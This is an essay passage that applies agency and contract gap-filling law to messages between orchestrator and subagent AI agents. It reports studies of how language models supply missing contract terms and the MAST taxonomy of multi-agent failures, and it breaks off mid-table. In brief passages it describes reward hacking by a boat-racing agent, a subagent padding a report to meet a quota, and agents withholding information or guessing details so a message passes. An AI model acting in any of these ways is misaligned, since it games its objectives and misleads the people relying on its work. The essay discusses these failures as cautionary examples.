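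Under section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning controls. Otherwise the standard is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the instructions, given the context, the facts the agent has notice of and the agent's duty of loyalty.

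The English case *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872) shows how such a rule works. A merchant in Liverpool ordered 500 tons of sugar from a firm in Mauritius that bought on commission, and allowed fifty tons more or less if this helped the firm find a suitable ship. The firm sent about 400 tons in one ship. The merchant refused it because he had meant a single cargo close to the full amount. The House of Lords decided that the merchant had to bear the loss, because his order could also be read as allowing several shipments and the firm had acted on that reading in good faith. An agent that notices an obvious ambiguity and can easily ask about it has a weaker case for relying on its own reading.

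Courts interpret a contract as of the time the parties made it, whereas section 2.02 requires an agent's understanding to be reasonable when the agent decides how to act. Facts discovered during the work can therefore change the proper reading of an instruction. This rule suits subagents, which often learn most of what they know after the handoff.

These rules are only a guide to good reading here, because no court treats a subagent as its orchestrator's legal agent. It is even disputed whether a language model can intend anything in the legal sense. Arbel and Hoffman cite the legal scholar James Toomey, who argues that an AI agent can no more intend to conclude a contract than a cloud that happens to spell out a sentence can intend to communicate.

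### Which Northgate?

In the invented handoff, the orchestrator wrote "Look into Northgate's late deliveries and report any breach" and meant Northgate Packaging. Suppose the subagent took "Northgate" to mean Northgate Haulage. If the orchestrator had never come across the haulage company, and the subagent had opened only that company's folder, neither had reason to know what the other meant. Two traders in this position would have no contract, as in the Peerless case.

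Now suppose the orchestrator had seen both folders and had good reason to expect that the subagent would open the haulier's first. If the subagent still had no reason to suspect a second company, the subagent's meaning would prevail under section 201. Between traders this is fair, because the careless party bears the loss. Here the rule would produce a report on the wrong company, and the loss would fall on the purchasing manager, whose request was clear.

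Under Section 202, a court would read the manager's request and the handoff together because they belong to the same transaction. The manager's words "our 2025 supply agreement" would then lead the court to the right company, Northgate Packaging. The subagent can't do this because it has only the handoff. None of the five canons helps it much, and the word "deliveries" fits a haulage company at least as well as a carton maker.

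Under the agency rule, what the subagent may do depends on what it finds. If the files it searches mention only one Northgate, it can reasonably investigate that company, even if it proves to be the wrong one. Once a search turns up both names, the subagent has notice of the ambiguity and can no longer assume the first folder is the right one. It could check both companies' delivery records and label each result, which would take a few more searches and give the manager the right answer under either reading. This works because reading files is harmless. If the handoff had told the subagent to send Northgate a notice of breach, covering both readings would mean accusing a company that might have done nothing wrong.

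## Hadley v. Baxendale: rules that fill what an agreement leaves out

Rules of interpretation can't recover the manager's ban on contacting Northgate, because the orchestrator left it out of the handoff. Contracts have gaps like this too, and courts fill them with default rules when they have to resolve a dispute. The best-known example comes from a case about a flour mill, and lawyers and economists still argue about whether and why its rule is a good one.

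### Why contracts have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out exceptions. The parties probably don't mean it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every situation that could arise, and the paper lists reasons why people rarely manage to write one.

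The simplest reason contracts leave things out is that adding clauses takes work. The pea seller could add clauses about hurricanes, floods and strikes, but both sides would have to think of them, agree on them and write them down, and most would never matter. People also can't write clauses about events they haven't imagined. Some facts matter a great deal to the parties but are little use in a contract because nobody could prove them in court. For example, a company that licenses its name to a restaurant owner cares how hard the owner works, but a judge can't measure effort.

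Even a clause that costs little to write can be expensive later, because a detailed contract gives the parties more to dispute. Schwartz and Scott (2003), in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, imagine two firms choosing between a detailed contract and a simple one. The detailed contract would bring them $15 and cost $5 to write, leaving $10, while the simple one would bring $8 and cost $1, leaving $7. But if the detailed contract has a 30% chance of leading to a trial that costs $12, it leaves them only $6.40 on average, and the simple contract is better.

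Parties also leave gaps on purpose. They may plan to settle a point later, when they expect to know more, or they may prefer to leave it to a judge who will know what happened. Sometimes one party keeps quiet to avoid revealing valuable information. For instance, a customer with an unusually urgent parcel may not mention the urgency for fear that the carrier will raise the price.

### The broken shaft

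Joseph and Jonah Hadley ran a successful flour mill in Gloucester Docks (Conway-Jones, 2016, *How a Gloucester Flour Mill Made Legal History*). In May 1853 the crank shaft of the mill's steam engine broke and the mill stopped. The engine's makers, in Greenwich, needed the old shaft as a pattern for a new one, so the Hadleys sent a servant to Pickford & Co., a firm of carriers whose senior partner was Joseph Baxendale.

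The statement of facts in the Court of Exchequer's *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854) records that the servant told Pickford's clerk the mill had stopped and the shaft must go immediately. The clerk replied that if the shaft came in by noon, it would reach Greenwich the next day. The Hadleys handed it over before noon and paid £2 4s. for the journey. Pickford neglected the shipment, so the new shaft came several days late and the mill stayed idle. The Hadleys sued for their lost profits, and a jury awarded them damages.

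Baron Alderson, who gave the court's judgment, ordered a new trial because the jury should not have considered the lost profits. Someone who breaks a contract must pay for losses that arise naturally, in the usual course of things. They must pay for unusual losses only if both parties could reasonably have had these in mind as a probable result when they made the contract. A carrier who knows of no special circumstances therefore owes only for the ordinary consequences of delay. Alderson reasoned that delivering a broken shaft late does not ordinarily stop a mill, because the miller might have a spare, or faults in other machinery might have stopped the mill anyway.

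Alderson said the Hadleys had told the carrier only that the article was a broken mill shaft and that they were the millers. This is hard to reconcile with the statement of facts, in which the clerk was told that the mill had stopped. The legal scholar Richard Danzig found evidence both ways on whether the Hadleys gave notice. Course materials by Whitney describe one attempt to reconcile the two accounts, which is that perhaps nobody told the clerk that the shaft was the sole cause of the stoppage, or that there was no spare. If this is right, the clerk knew the mill had stopped but hadn't been told that restarting it depended on the delivery. An orchestrator could make the same mistake by writing "the manager is about to renegotiate with Northgate" and expecting the subagent to work out that it shouldn't email the supplier.

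The rule in *Hadley* is a default, since a miller and a carrier may agree that the carrier will pay for lost profits. One of Alderson's reasons for the rule was that the parties could have agreed on special terms if the carrier had known of the special risk, and it would be unjust to deprive them of that chance.

### Defaults that make people speak

The usual advice to courts and legislators is to supply the term that most parties would have chosen. Lawyers call this a majoritarian default, and it is meant to save people the trouble of writing the term themselves. For example, when a seller fails to deliver, a court commonly awards the buyer the difference between the market price and the contract price. If the buyer had agreed to pay £10 for a sack of flour that now costs £12, the seller owes £2. A judge needs only the two prices to apply this rule, whatever the goods are.

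In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner proposed a different kind of default in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. They argued that it can be better to choose a rule that the more informed party dislikes. To escape the rule, that party has to propose another term, and the proposal reveals what the party knows. They called this a penalty default, where the penalty is the unwelcome term.

*Hadley* became the standard example. Suppose most of a carrier's customers lose little when a parcel is late, a few lose a great deal, and the carrier can't tell which are which. If the carrier had to compensate every loss in full, it would charge everyone a price based on the average. A mill owner would then have no reason to mention the stopped mill, because the owner would be fully compensated anyway and less urgent customers would help pay for it. The carrier would therefore take the same care with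 every parcel, which is too little for the mill's shaft and too much for parcels that nobody urgently needs.

Under the *Hadley* rule, a mill owner who stays silent bears the lost profits. This gives the owner a reason to explain the urgency and pay extra for better protection, and the carrier learns which parcel to put on the first train. Customers with ordinary parcels can still say nothing, so only a few people have to negotiate.

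### Doubts about penalty defaults

The mill owner will speak up only if the gain exceeds the cost of negotiating special terms, as Schwartz and Scott (2016) show with a shipping example in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*. Suppose full protection is worth £20 more to the owner than ordinary protection, and the carrier charges £12 more for it. The owner would gain £8 before negotiating costs. If negotiating costs £10, the owner stays silent, and the carrier doesn't learn that the owner values full protection.

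With other numbers, full compensation is the rule that leads customers to reveal information. Customers with little to lose may say so to get a lower price, and the carrier can then infer that those who stay silent have more at stake. To choose the right rule, a legislator would need to know what extra care is worth to each kind of customer, what it costs the carrier, how many customers of each kind there are and what negotiation costs. These facts would also differ between railways, lorries and aircraft. Schwartz and Scott conclude that, for the drafters of legal codes, useful penalty defaults are a "null set".

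They think majoritarian defaults are nearly as hard to write. If two-thirds of firms gain 100 each from one rule and the other third gain 220 each from its rival, the rule that the minority prefers produces the larger total gain, so counting how many firms prefer each rule isn't enough. The best rule also varies by trade. A buyer of wheat should report defects sooner than a buyer of machines, because wheat spoils. In their 2003 article, Schwartz and Scott had already argued that a default is useful to firms only if it is fairly simple, suits very different circumstances and depends on facts that a court can easily establish. Their argument covers only contracts between businesses.

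The economist Eric Maskin doubted that carriers need a penalty default. Schwartz and Scott describe his alternative, in which the carrier promises everyone full compensation and gives a small discount to customers who declare in advance how much a delay would cost them. Since customers receive full compensation either way, they all take the discount and the carrier learns what it needs. Schwartz and Scott are unsure whether this would still work if customers had to spend money to make their declarations credible. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, disputes the theory's assumption that the loss from a breach is certain. A miller usually knows only that a delay might stop the mill, and may decide that the risk isn't worth mentioning.

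Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, argues that penalty defaults don't exist. Ayres replied with *Ya-Huh* in the same symposium, in the Florida State University Law Review's *Volume 33, Number 3*. Ayres counts any rule that leads parties to reveal private information as a penalty default. Schwartz and Scott object that this definition makes nearly every default a penalty default, since a party that replaces any rule reveals something by doing so. *Hadley* fits both the majoritarian and penalty default theories. If few customers face unusual losses, most would choose limited damages at a low price, which makes the rule majoritarian. Alderson's remark that such losses don't occur "in the great multitude of cases" supports this reading, while the remark about special terms is closer to Ayres and Gertner's penalty default theory.

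Posner had objected that nobody could gather the data to test the theory or add up all the effects. Geis (2005) tried to do so in *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale*, using marketing research on what buyers would pay for Coca-Cola, pound cake and a pen to simulate a market for each. The *Hadley* rule did better than full compensation in these simulations. The advantage disappeared when buyers who valued the goods highly were much more likely to suffer special losses or had much higher negotiating costs, or when most of the benefit of better-targeted care went to the other buyers. Soft drinks rarely cause the kind of loss that the Hadleys suffered, so the study is better evidence that such calculations are possible than that the rule suits carriers.

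A penalty default also has to hurt the party that could have spoken. The rule of reading an unclear insurance policy against the insurer looks like a penalty default, since an insurer can avoid it by writing clearly. But Boardman (2013) argues in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* that the incentive to write clearly is weak if the rule affects all insurers equally and their customers ultimately pay for it.

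### When a term is worth writing

A simple model can illustrate which gaps an orchestrator should fill in advance. Let $p$ be the chance that a question arises during the task, $q$ the chance that the subagent answers it wrongly if the message is silent, and $L$ the loss from a wrong answer. Leaving the term out then has an expected cost of $p \times q \times L$. If writing the term costs $c$, it is worth writing when

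$$c < p \times q \times L.$$

The ban on contacting Northgate can serve as an example, with invented figures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the subagent will have some reason to contact the supplier. If it does, and nobody has forbidden contact, there is a 30% chance that it will guess wrongly and go ahead. Contact would lead to a loss of $500, perhaps because Northgate would learn of the investigation and prepare its excuses. The expected loss without the ban is 0.2 × 0.3 × $500, or $30, while writing "Do not contact Northgate" costs about a cent. With the other figures unchanged, the orchestrator should include the ban unless the chance of a wrong guess is below one in ten thousand.

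The subagent will certainly have to choose between writing dates as "27 February" and "27 Feb", and it may have a 50% chance of choosing the form that the manager likes less. But if the wrong form does only a cent's worth of harm, the expected loss is half a cent, and the instruction isn't worth writing. This formatting question is five times as likely to arise as the question of contact but matters far less, so the chance that a question will arise is a poor guide to what a handoff should include.

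A subagent that guesses well needs fewer instructions, because a lower $q$ reduces the value of every term. Experiments are needed to measure how accurately language models fill gaps and how much of a burden it is to let them ask questions.

The one-cent figure covers writing a term the orchestrator already has. The manager had supplied the ban, so the orchestrator only had to copy it. Finding terms that nobody has mentioned can cost much more. If the orchestrator had to consider 5,000 possible questions at a cent each, it would spend $50 to find one worth $30.

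The model doesn't cover events that nobody foresaw, because the orchestrator can't estimate $p$ for a question it hasn't thought of. Suppose the subagent discovers that Northgate Packaging became insolvent in April and that an accountant now answers its letters. It's unclear whether the ban on contact applies to the accountant. Businesses sometimes prepare for such events by combining specific duties with a general one. Schwartz and Scott describe franchise contracts that list many precise duties and then require the franchisee to use "best efforts". When something unexpected happens, a court can infer the purpose of the deal from the precise duties and judge the franchisee's efforts against that purpose.

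A reason can also help fill gaps in a handoff. If the manager had said that Northgate must not learn of the investigation, and the orchestrator had passed this on, the subagent could have worked out that the accountant was off limits too. But the manager gave no reason, and the orchestrator would risk misleading the subagent by making one up.

### The boxes and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the theory of incomplete contracts to AI in 2018, mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much reward as possible. The developer specifies the reward with a formula, which, like a contract, can leave out things the developer wants. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to score highly by circling around targets without ever finishing the race.

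Most of the reasons for gaps in contracts have counterparts in reward design. Developers can't think of every situation, careful design costs money, and current methods can't teach some aims. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that developers should plan for them as the normal case.

Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody later puts a vase of water in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker whose contract specified only payment per box would walk around the vase. The worker knows that the employer could deduct the damage or dismiss them, that other people would disapprove, and that they would feel ashamed. Because both parties know in advance that courts, customs and conscience will supply the missing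 term, they can safely sign a contract that leaves so much out.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that AI systems will also need to draw on norms from outside their instructions. They recommend that a system learn to predict what the people around it would judge to be wrong, and count that judgment against an action. They prefer this to a fixed list of values because the right answer depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, the worker should perhaps let the vase break, unless the patients believe that the vase is sacred. Fines and dismissal seem hard to apply to machines, but a developer could build in something like the worker's conscience.

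Today's language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so an agent that runs on one probably needs no instruction about vases. Short handoffs can work because the subagent has already learned much of what people generally consider acceptable. It is less likely to have learned the customs of a particular office. Most companies would see nothing wrong with asking a supplier for delivery records, so a purchasing department that never warns suppliers about an investigation has to say so in the handoff or somewhere else the subagent will read.

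Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also give a reason to leave out some terms that are easy to specify. Economists have shown that paying teachers according to test scores can draw effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a subagent told to list at least ten late deliveries may pad the list with doubtful ones. The $p \times q \times L$ model leaves out this effect because it treats each term separately.

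### Defaults between agents

Agents have no contract law, but several things can fill the gaps in a handoff. The subagent's system prompt, which contains standing instructions from its developer, might forbid it to write to anyone outside the company. Its role description also matters, since a "records analyst" is probably less inclined to email a supplier than a "supplier liaison". A project instruction file can set rules for every agent that loads it. The model's habits from training fill whatever gaps remain.

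Permissions are stricter than defaults. If the developer gives the subagent no email tool, or requires a person to approve every email, the orchestrator can't override that restriction in the handoff. Lawyers use the term "mandatory rule" for a rule that the parties can't replace. Mandatory rules suit actions that are rarely necessary and could do serious harm if done wrong. A default is better when many legitimate tasks need an exception.

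Schwartz and Scott's objection to legal defaults is weaker for agent handoffs. Drafters of a commercial code must write rules for every trade in a country, but a developer may be writing for a single purchasing department. The developer can ask the manager what the department wants, read the traces of past tasks to see which gaps caused trouble, and change a bad rule the same day.

A developer can also copy the way a penalty default forces a party to share information. If a handoff about a supplier doesn't identify the contract, the subagent could return it with a note of what is missing. A penalty default works only if the miller wants to avoid a loss, whereas this check only requires the orchestrator to read the note and send a better message. But the orchestrator may guess the missing detail to get its message accepted, and the user has to wait while the agents exchange messages.

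In other respects, handoffs between agents differ from contracts. A judge fills a gap after a dispute has arisen, with evidence and argument from both sides, while a subagent fills it alone in the middle of the task and may not mention that it did so. The rule in *Hadley* decides whether the miller or the carrier bears a loss, but an orchestrator has no money to lose, so damages have no direct equivalent. A developer could instead reduce a model's reward during training whenever it omits something important, but would then have to specify what counts as important, and that specification would have gaps too.

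Often one company owns both agents. Neither then has a reason to hide information to get a better price, so an omission is more likely to be an oversight than a tactic. When the agents belong to different companies, as a buyer's and a seller's might, they have reasons to withhold information, and the comparison with contracts is closer.

Unlike contracting parties, an orchestrator and its subagent sometimes run on the same model. The orchestrator may then predict well how the subagent will fill a gap, because it would fill the gap the same way. This helps only if the orchestrator accounts for the fact that the subagent hasn't seen the earlier conversation. The two may also overlook the same question, in which case a second reader adds little protection.

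For the purchasing department, a sensible default would be that subagents may read any company file but may not contact a supplier unless the handoff names the person to contact. With this rule in the subagent's system prompt, the orchestrator's failure to pass on the manager's ban would probably have done no harm. A task that did require a call to the supplier would have to wait until the orchestrator added a name. That might take a few minutes, whereas an email can't be withdrawn once Northgate has read it.

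## The masked-contract experiment: how well language models supply missing terms

How much an orchestrator can safely leave out depends on how well the subagent guesses what is missing. Arbel and Hoffman, two American law professors, tested this kind of guessing in *Generative Gap Filling*, a draft article from August 2026. They took real signed contracts, hid one term in each, and asked people and language models to predict it. The models did far better than the people. But the models did much worse on terms that differ from what such contracts usually say, and those are the most important terms to include in a handoff.

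### Three contracts

One contract, between a talent agency and the rapper Polo G, promised the artist $40,000 ahead of a European tour. Arbel and Hoffman invented a dispute in which the artist slips, is injured and has to cancel the show. The clause they hid gave the agency its commission even if no show took place, unless the agency's gross negligence was the reason. Readers saw the rest of the contract, with the names changed, and chose between four answers. The agency could get no commission because there was no fee to take it from, no commission because an emergency cancels all payments, part of its commission, or its full commission, which was the right answer.

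In another contract, an injured worker agrees to pay a law firm 33.3% of any money recovered before the firm files a complaint and 40% of any money recovered afterward. In the dispute, the worker accepts $60,000 directly from the employer a day after signing, without consulting the firm. Under the hidden clause, clients who settle without their lawyers' knowledge or consent still owe the full fee, here about $20,000.

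The last contract requires Milo's Tea to buy all its bottles of certain types from a manufacturer, CKS. In the dispute, Milo's says it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles. CKS makes and stores them for months, and then Milo's refuses to take them. The hidden clause lets CKS charge for stock it holds because of a purchase order or forecast, so Milo's has to pay.

With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. Readers who answered correctly got a second question on a detail of the clause, such as which percentage the worker owed. A random guesser would get both right 6.25% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman used fixed options because grading free answers would have reopened the arguments about correct interpretation that they wanted to avoid.

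The experiment tested 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice, and six language models, each run twenty times without tools. Arbel and Hoffman took the contracts from PACER, a paywalled American court database, so they probably weren't in the models' training data.

### People and models

On the main question about each hidden clause, members of the public were right 55% of the time on average, and law students did slightly better. Lawyers scored 59% and the models 88%. The models' scores ranged from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

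The public did worst on the rapper's contract, at 32%, even though another section said that a cancellation "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission". The hidden clause added little beyond the exception for gross negligence. The experiment therefore partly measured how carefully people read a long document for an online survey. Careful reading helps much less with a handoff of one or two sentences.

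On the bottle contract, lawyers scored 37.5% and the public 61.6%. In *Contract MadLibs*, a summary of the study, Hoffman explains that most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought Milo's had to pay only for signed purchase orders. They believed this was the industry's usual arrangement, which was a sensible guess, but these two companies had agreed on something else.

In the bottle contract, the models correctly decided in 84 of 120 runs that Milo's had to pay, but got the price wrong in all 84. The hidden clause let CKS charge either the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage. In 81 of the runs, the model chose the price listed in the contract's first section, which was prominent but applied to a different question. Across all three contracts, the models got both questions right 54% of the time, compared with about 26% for people.

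### How much came from the contract

A model could score well just by knowing what such contracts usually say. To test this, Arbel and Hoffman told the models that someone had forgotten to attach the contract, and gave them only its title and the questions. The models were still right 68% of the time. They did as well as before on the fee agreement and the bottles, but only slightly better than chance on the rapper's contract.

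Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the specific text. The scores fit this estimate, since the models were 63 points above chance with the contract and 43 points above chance without it, about two-thirds as far. But the split varies greatly between contracts. General knowledge was enough for the fee agreement but almost useless for the rapper's commission.

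In another test, they rewrote each contract to favour the other side but kept the same questions and answer options. Accuracy fell to 60%, but it is unclear which answers counted as correct. Hoffman says the models switched to incorrect predictions, which implies that the original clause was still the right answer and that 60% of predictions still matched it. The article also uses 60% as an estimate of accuracy on unusual deals, which makes sense only if the right answer was reversed along with the contract. On either reading, the rewrite changed some predictions and left many unchanged, and the article calls the models "excessively obstinate".

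The models might also have been good at spotting the right option in a list. Arbel and Hoffman therefore hid clauses in 145 newly filed agreements and asked only whether a given party should win. For each model, they selected the disputes that other models had mostly got wrong without the contract. On these, seeing the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, which is a large gain but still no better than chance. Arbel and Hoffman also asked the models to write the missing provision. Another model graded these attempts and accepted 53% when the writer had seen only a description of the dispute, and 61% when it had seen the contract. This task is closer to a subagent's work, because a subagent isn't given four options to choose from.

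### Ordinary and unusual terms

Three contracts are a small sample, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the four-option test on 119 commercial contracts, most of which companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2026. The six models were right 87% of the time overall. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, did as well on the 112 contracts filed after their training data ended as on the rest, so memory can't explain the result.

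Accuracy depended heavily on the type of contract. The models recovered 98% of hidden terms in promissory notes and 95% in credit agreements, which mostly follow templates. They recovered only 61% in indemnification provisions, where one party promises to cover the other's losses and the details are usually negotiated.

All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and in each the hidden clause reversed a convention. For example, one licence let the licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the owner's consent. On two of the five, all six models chose the same wrong answer. Arbel and Hoffman warn that a panel of models therefore doesn't provide independent verification. An orchestrator that asks a second model to check a subagent's guess has the same problem, since both may assume the usual term.

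Arbel and Hoffman then had a model sort all 119 hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual market practice or legal default. Accuracy in supplying the missing clauses was 93.6% for those that did and 59.8% for those that went against it. They call this evidence suggestive because experts might have sorted some clauses differently. A model that always gave the usual term would have scored close to zero on the unusual clauses, so the contracts' text evidently helped a good deal.

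### Three objections

The experiment responded to critics of an earlier article, *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2024), which argued that language models could help courts interpret contracts. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) objected that no experiment could show a model's interpretation to be correct, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". In the critics' view, the earlier article was circular because it defined accuracy as the best guess at what the parties would have said, and then treated the model's answer as that guess. They compared this to measuring the sun's temperature by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal, since even a large and careful survey would measure only what people think the temperature is.

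Hiding a term largely answers this objection, since the parties wrote the term and anyone can look it up. But someone still has to interpret the clause to decide which option matches it. The bottle clause also covers stock held for more than three months, and one of the "wrong" options was that Milo's had to pay because CKS had held the bottles so long. Arbel and Hoffman admit that this option is tempting and the clause's grammar is awkward.

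A bigger limitation is that the parties had thought about and agreed on every hidden term, so the experiment can't show what they would have said about a question that never occurred to them. It also provides little evidence about gaps that parties leave because they disagree, which Arbel and Hoffman call true gaps. Such disagreement should be rare between an orchestrator and its subagent.

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi raised the separate concern that a model's answer may depend on a question's wording. The 2024 article had tried 20 paraphrases of each of five questions. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that Choi expanded this to 2,000 paraphrases of each and found the models unreliable. Arbel and Hoffman reply that Choi measured how much the models' confidence varied rather than how often the verdict changed. By their calculation from Choi's figures, GPT-4.1's verdict changed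 in at most 3% of paraphrases for two of the questions, in 2% to 9% for a third, and in 28% to 52% for the other two. They note that all five questions came from hard-fought appeals. On these figures, wording mattered little for the easier questions but could nearly decide the answer to the two hardest.

They also argue that people vary more than models do, but the figures they cite look about the same for both. A typical person's answers were 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer, and those of three models were 19.7 to 24.1 points away. Their criticism of Choi's method is stronger. One of Choi's measures used the probabilities that a model assigns to the first token of its answer, which often don't match the answer it goes on to write. *Flaw or Artifact* (2025), a study of language models in general, similarly found that much of their apparent sensitivity to wording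 comes from rigid scoring. The variation shrank substantially when another model judged the answers.

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, write about judges who ask a chatbot what a legal term ordinarily means. They show that extremely subtle, perhaps unintentional, changes to the question can produce opposite answers. Arbel and Hoffman would handle this through court procedure. A party that relied on a model would have to disclose the model, its version, the prompt and the settings, and the other side could run its own query. The parties could also name a model in the contract, so that neither could search for a favourable one after a dispute began.

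A subagent has no opponent to run a second query. The orchestrator may accidentally slant its wording, and the subagent usually sees only that version.

### What a subagent can restore

These results help to estimate $q$, the chance that a subagent answers a question wrongly when the handoff doesn't include the answer. In the earlier example, there was a 20% chance that the subagent would have a reason to contact Northgate, and a wrong decision would cost $500. Suppose the subagent errs as often as the models did on the 119 contracts. If the missing term is an ordinary one, the error rate is 6.4% and the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.064 × $500, or $6.40. If it is unusual, as the ban on contact probably is, the error rate is 40.2% and the expected loss is $40.20. With the same stakes, writing down an unusual term is therefore about six times as valuable as writing down an ordinary one.

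Error rates in real handoffs could well be higher, because the readers in the experiment knew that a clause was missing, where it belonged and what dispute it had to settle. A subagent about to email Northgate may not realise there is a question to answer.

Handoffs also contain much less evidence than contracts. Each clause of a contract is a clue to the others, because a party that accepts more risk will usually want a better price. The Northgate handoff is nine words long and contains almost no clues about contact. It is closer to the condition in which the models had only the contract's title and could rely only on what is usual.

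An orchestrator would benefit from knowing in advance which terms a subagent will guess wrongly. Arbel and Hoffman tried something similar, using two weaker models to predict which disputes would be hard. One attempt succeeded and another failed, and they found no reliable gain overall. What the user chose to say may be a better guide. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that people drafting a contract tend to write down what isn't obvious and leave out what is. If the same is true of requests, a restriction the user stated is more likely than most to be one the subagent would not assume. The orchestrator should copy it even if it seems minor, rather than replace it with its own idea of what is normal, since orchestrators also guess wrongly about unfamiliar things.

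The orchestrator can leave out much of the rest. It doesn't need to tell a capable subagent to report in the manager's language or to avoid altering the delivery records it is checking.

The orchestrator could also test a message before sending it. Arbel and Hoffman expect that parties who name a model in their contract will run the draft through it before signing to see how it would fill each gap. Grimmelmann and colleagues doubt the value of agreeing on models and prompts in advance, because parties who can foresee a dispute that clearly might as well negotiate the term itself. Testing a handoff is simpler. The orchestrator could show the draft to a fresh copy of the subagent's model, ask for a plan, and add the ban if the plan includes an email to Northgate. The test adds cost and delay, and it would miss questions that arise only after work begins.

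### Texts that agents write

Arbel and Hoffman end by warning that their method assumes people wrote the contract. The visible terms are clues to the hidden ones because people gave up some terms to get others. When AI agents draft a contract, the text may look the same even though no such bargaining took place. A model might still predict a hidden clause very accurately, but the prediction would no longer reveal what any person had wanted.

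Existing law offers little help with this. Agency law can determine whether a company is bound by a contract its agent made, but not what a clause means to a company when nobody there ever read or thought about it.

Arbel and Hoffman tentatively suggest looking for intent in what the person told the agent. The prompt would become "the new parol evidence". Parol evidence is evidence from outside a written contract about what the parties agreed. Parties could limit the prompt's use with a merger clause, which declares that the written contract is the whole agreement. Arbel and Hoffman don't claim to have solved the problem, but they say someone needs to start building the legal rules soon.

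A handoff message is also a text that an agent wrote and nobody negotiated. If the phrase "any breach" in the Northgate handoff had come from the manager, the subagent could reasonably infer that the manager cared about more than late deliveries. But the orchestrator wrote it, perhaps only because it was a natural way to end the sentence. The manager's request is better evidence of what the report should cover, which is another reason to attach it to the handoff word for word.

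Attaching the original request helps only if the subagent may rely on it. In their experiment, Sun and colleagues instructed the receiving model to treat the handoff as authoritative. Such an instruction works much like a merger clause, and a subagent that followed it strictly might ignore the manager's ban even with the original request in its context.

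## The MAST study: 1,600 records of multi-agent runs

The models in the masked-contract experiment knew that a term was missing, so records of agents' failures are a useful check on its results. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types, which they call the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). By its figures, unclear or incomplete communication could explain about 8% to 43% of the recorded failures. The range is wide because most of the labels describe what an agent did, not why.

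### From transcripts to labels

Two of the systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents playing the employees. In HyperAgent, a planner directs other agents that search, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. AG2 is a toolkit for building agents, and Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose systems. In one comparison, six of these systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, failed between 41% and 87% of their tasks, though the tasks differed from system to system.

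Six experts analyzed about 150 traces from five of the systems. They started without a list of failures, described whatever went wrong, and merged similar descriptions until new traces showed no new kinds of failure. Each expert spent a little over 20 hours. If they divided the traces evenly, they had around 50 minutes for each, and a trace averaged more than 15,000 lines, so they must have skimmed much of the text. A skimming reader will notice an agent that repeats the same step ten times, but an omission is easier to miss because the reader has to compare what one agent knew with what it told another.

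Three of the experts then tested whether they could apply the list consistently. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two readers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck. Suppose two readers check 100 traces for a failure and each finds it in 10. Labelling at random at that rate, they would still agree on about 82 traces, mostly because both would usually answer "no". If they actually agree on 94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

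The experts' kappa was only 0.24 on the first five traces. They rewrote the definitions and reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on five more. The study's headline figure of 0.88 is the average of the last two rounds, which covered ten traces in total. The experts also reached 0.79 on Magentic-One and OpenManus, which they had kept out of the earlier work.

OpenAI's language model o1 labelled most of the collection, using the definitions and some worked examples. Cemri and colleagues compared its labels with the experts' on the traces from the third round and found agreement on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. The model found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported were ones the experts had not marked. Errors at this rate matter little for the counts of common failures but could easily double or halve the count of a rare one.

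### The fourteen failure modes

The table gives each type's share of all recorded failures. These are not shares of runs, because one run can contain several failures. The April 2025 version of the paper used just over 200 traces, and the October version used the full collection.

| Group | Failure mode | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.0% | 11.8% |
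| | Disobeying the role specification | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 1.7% | 0.9% |
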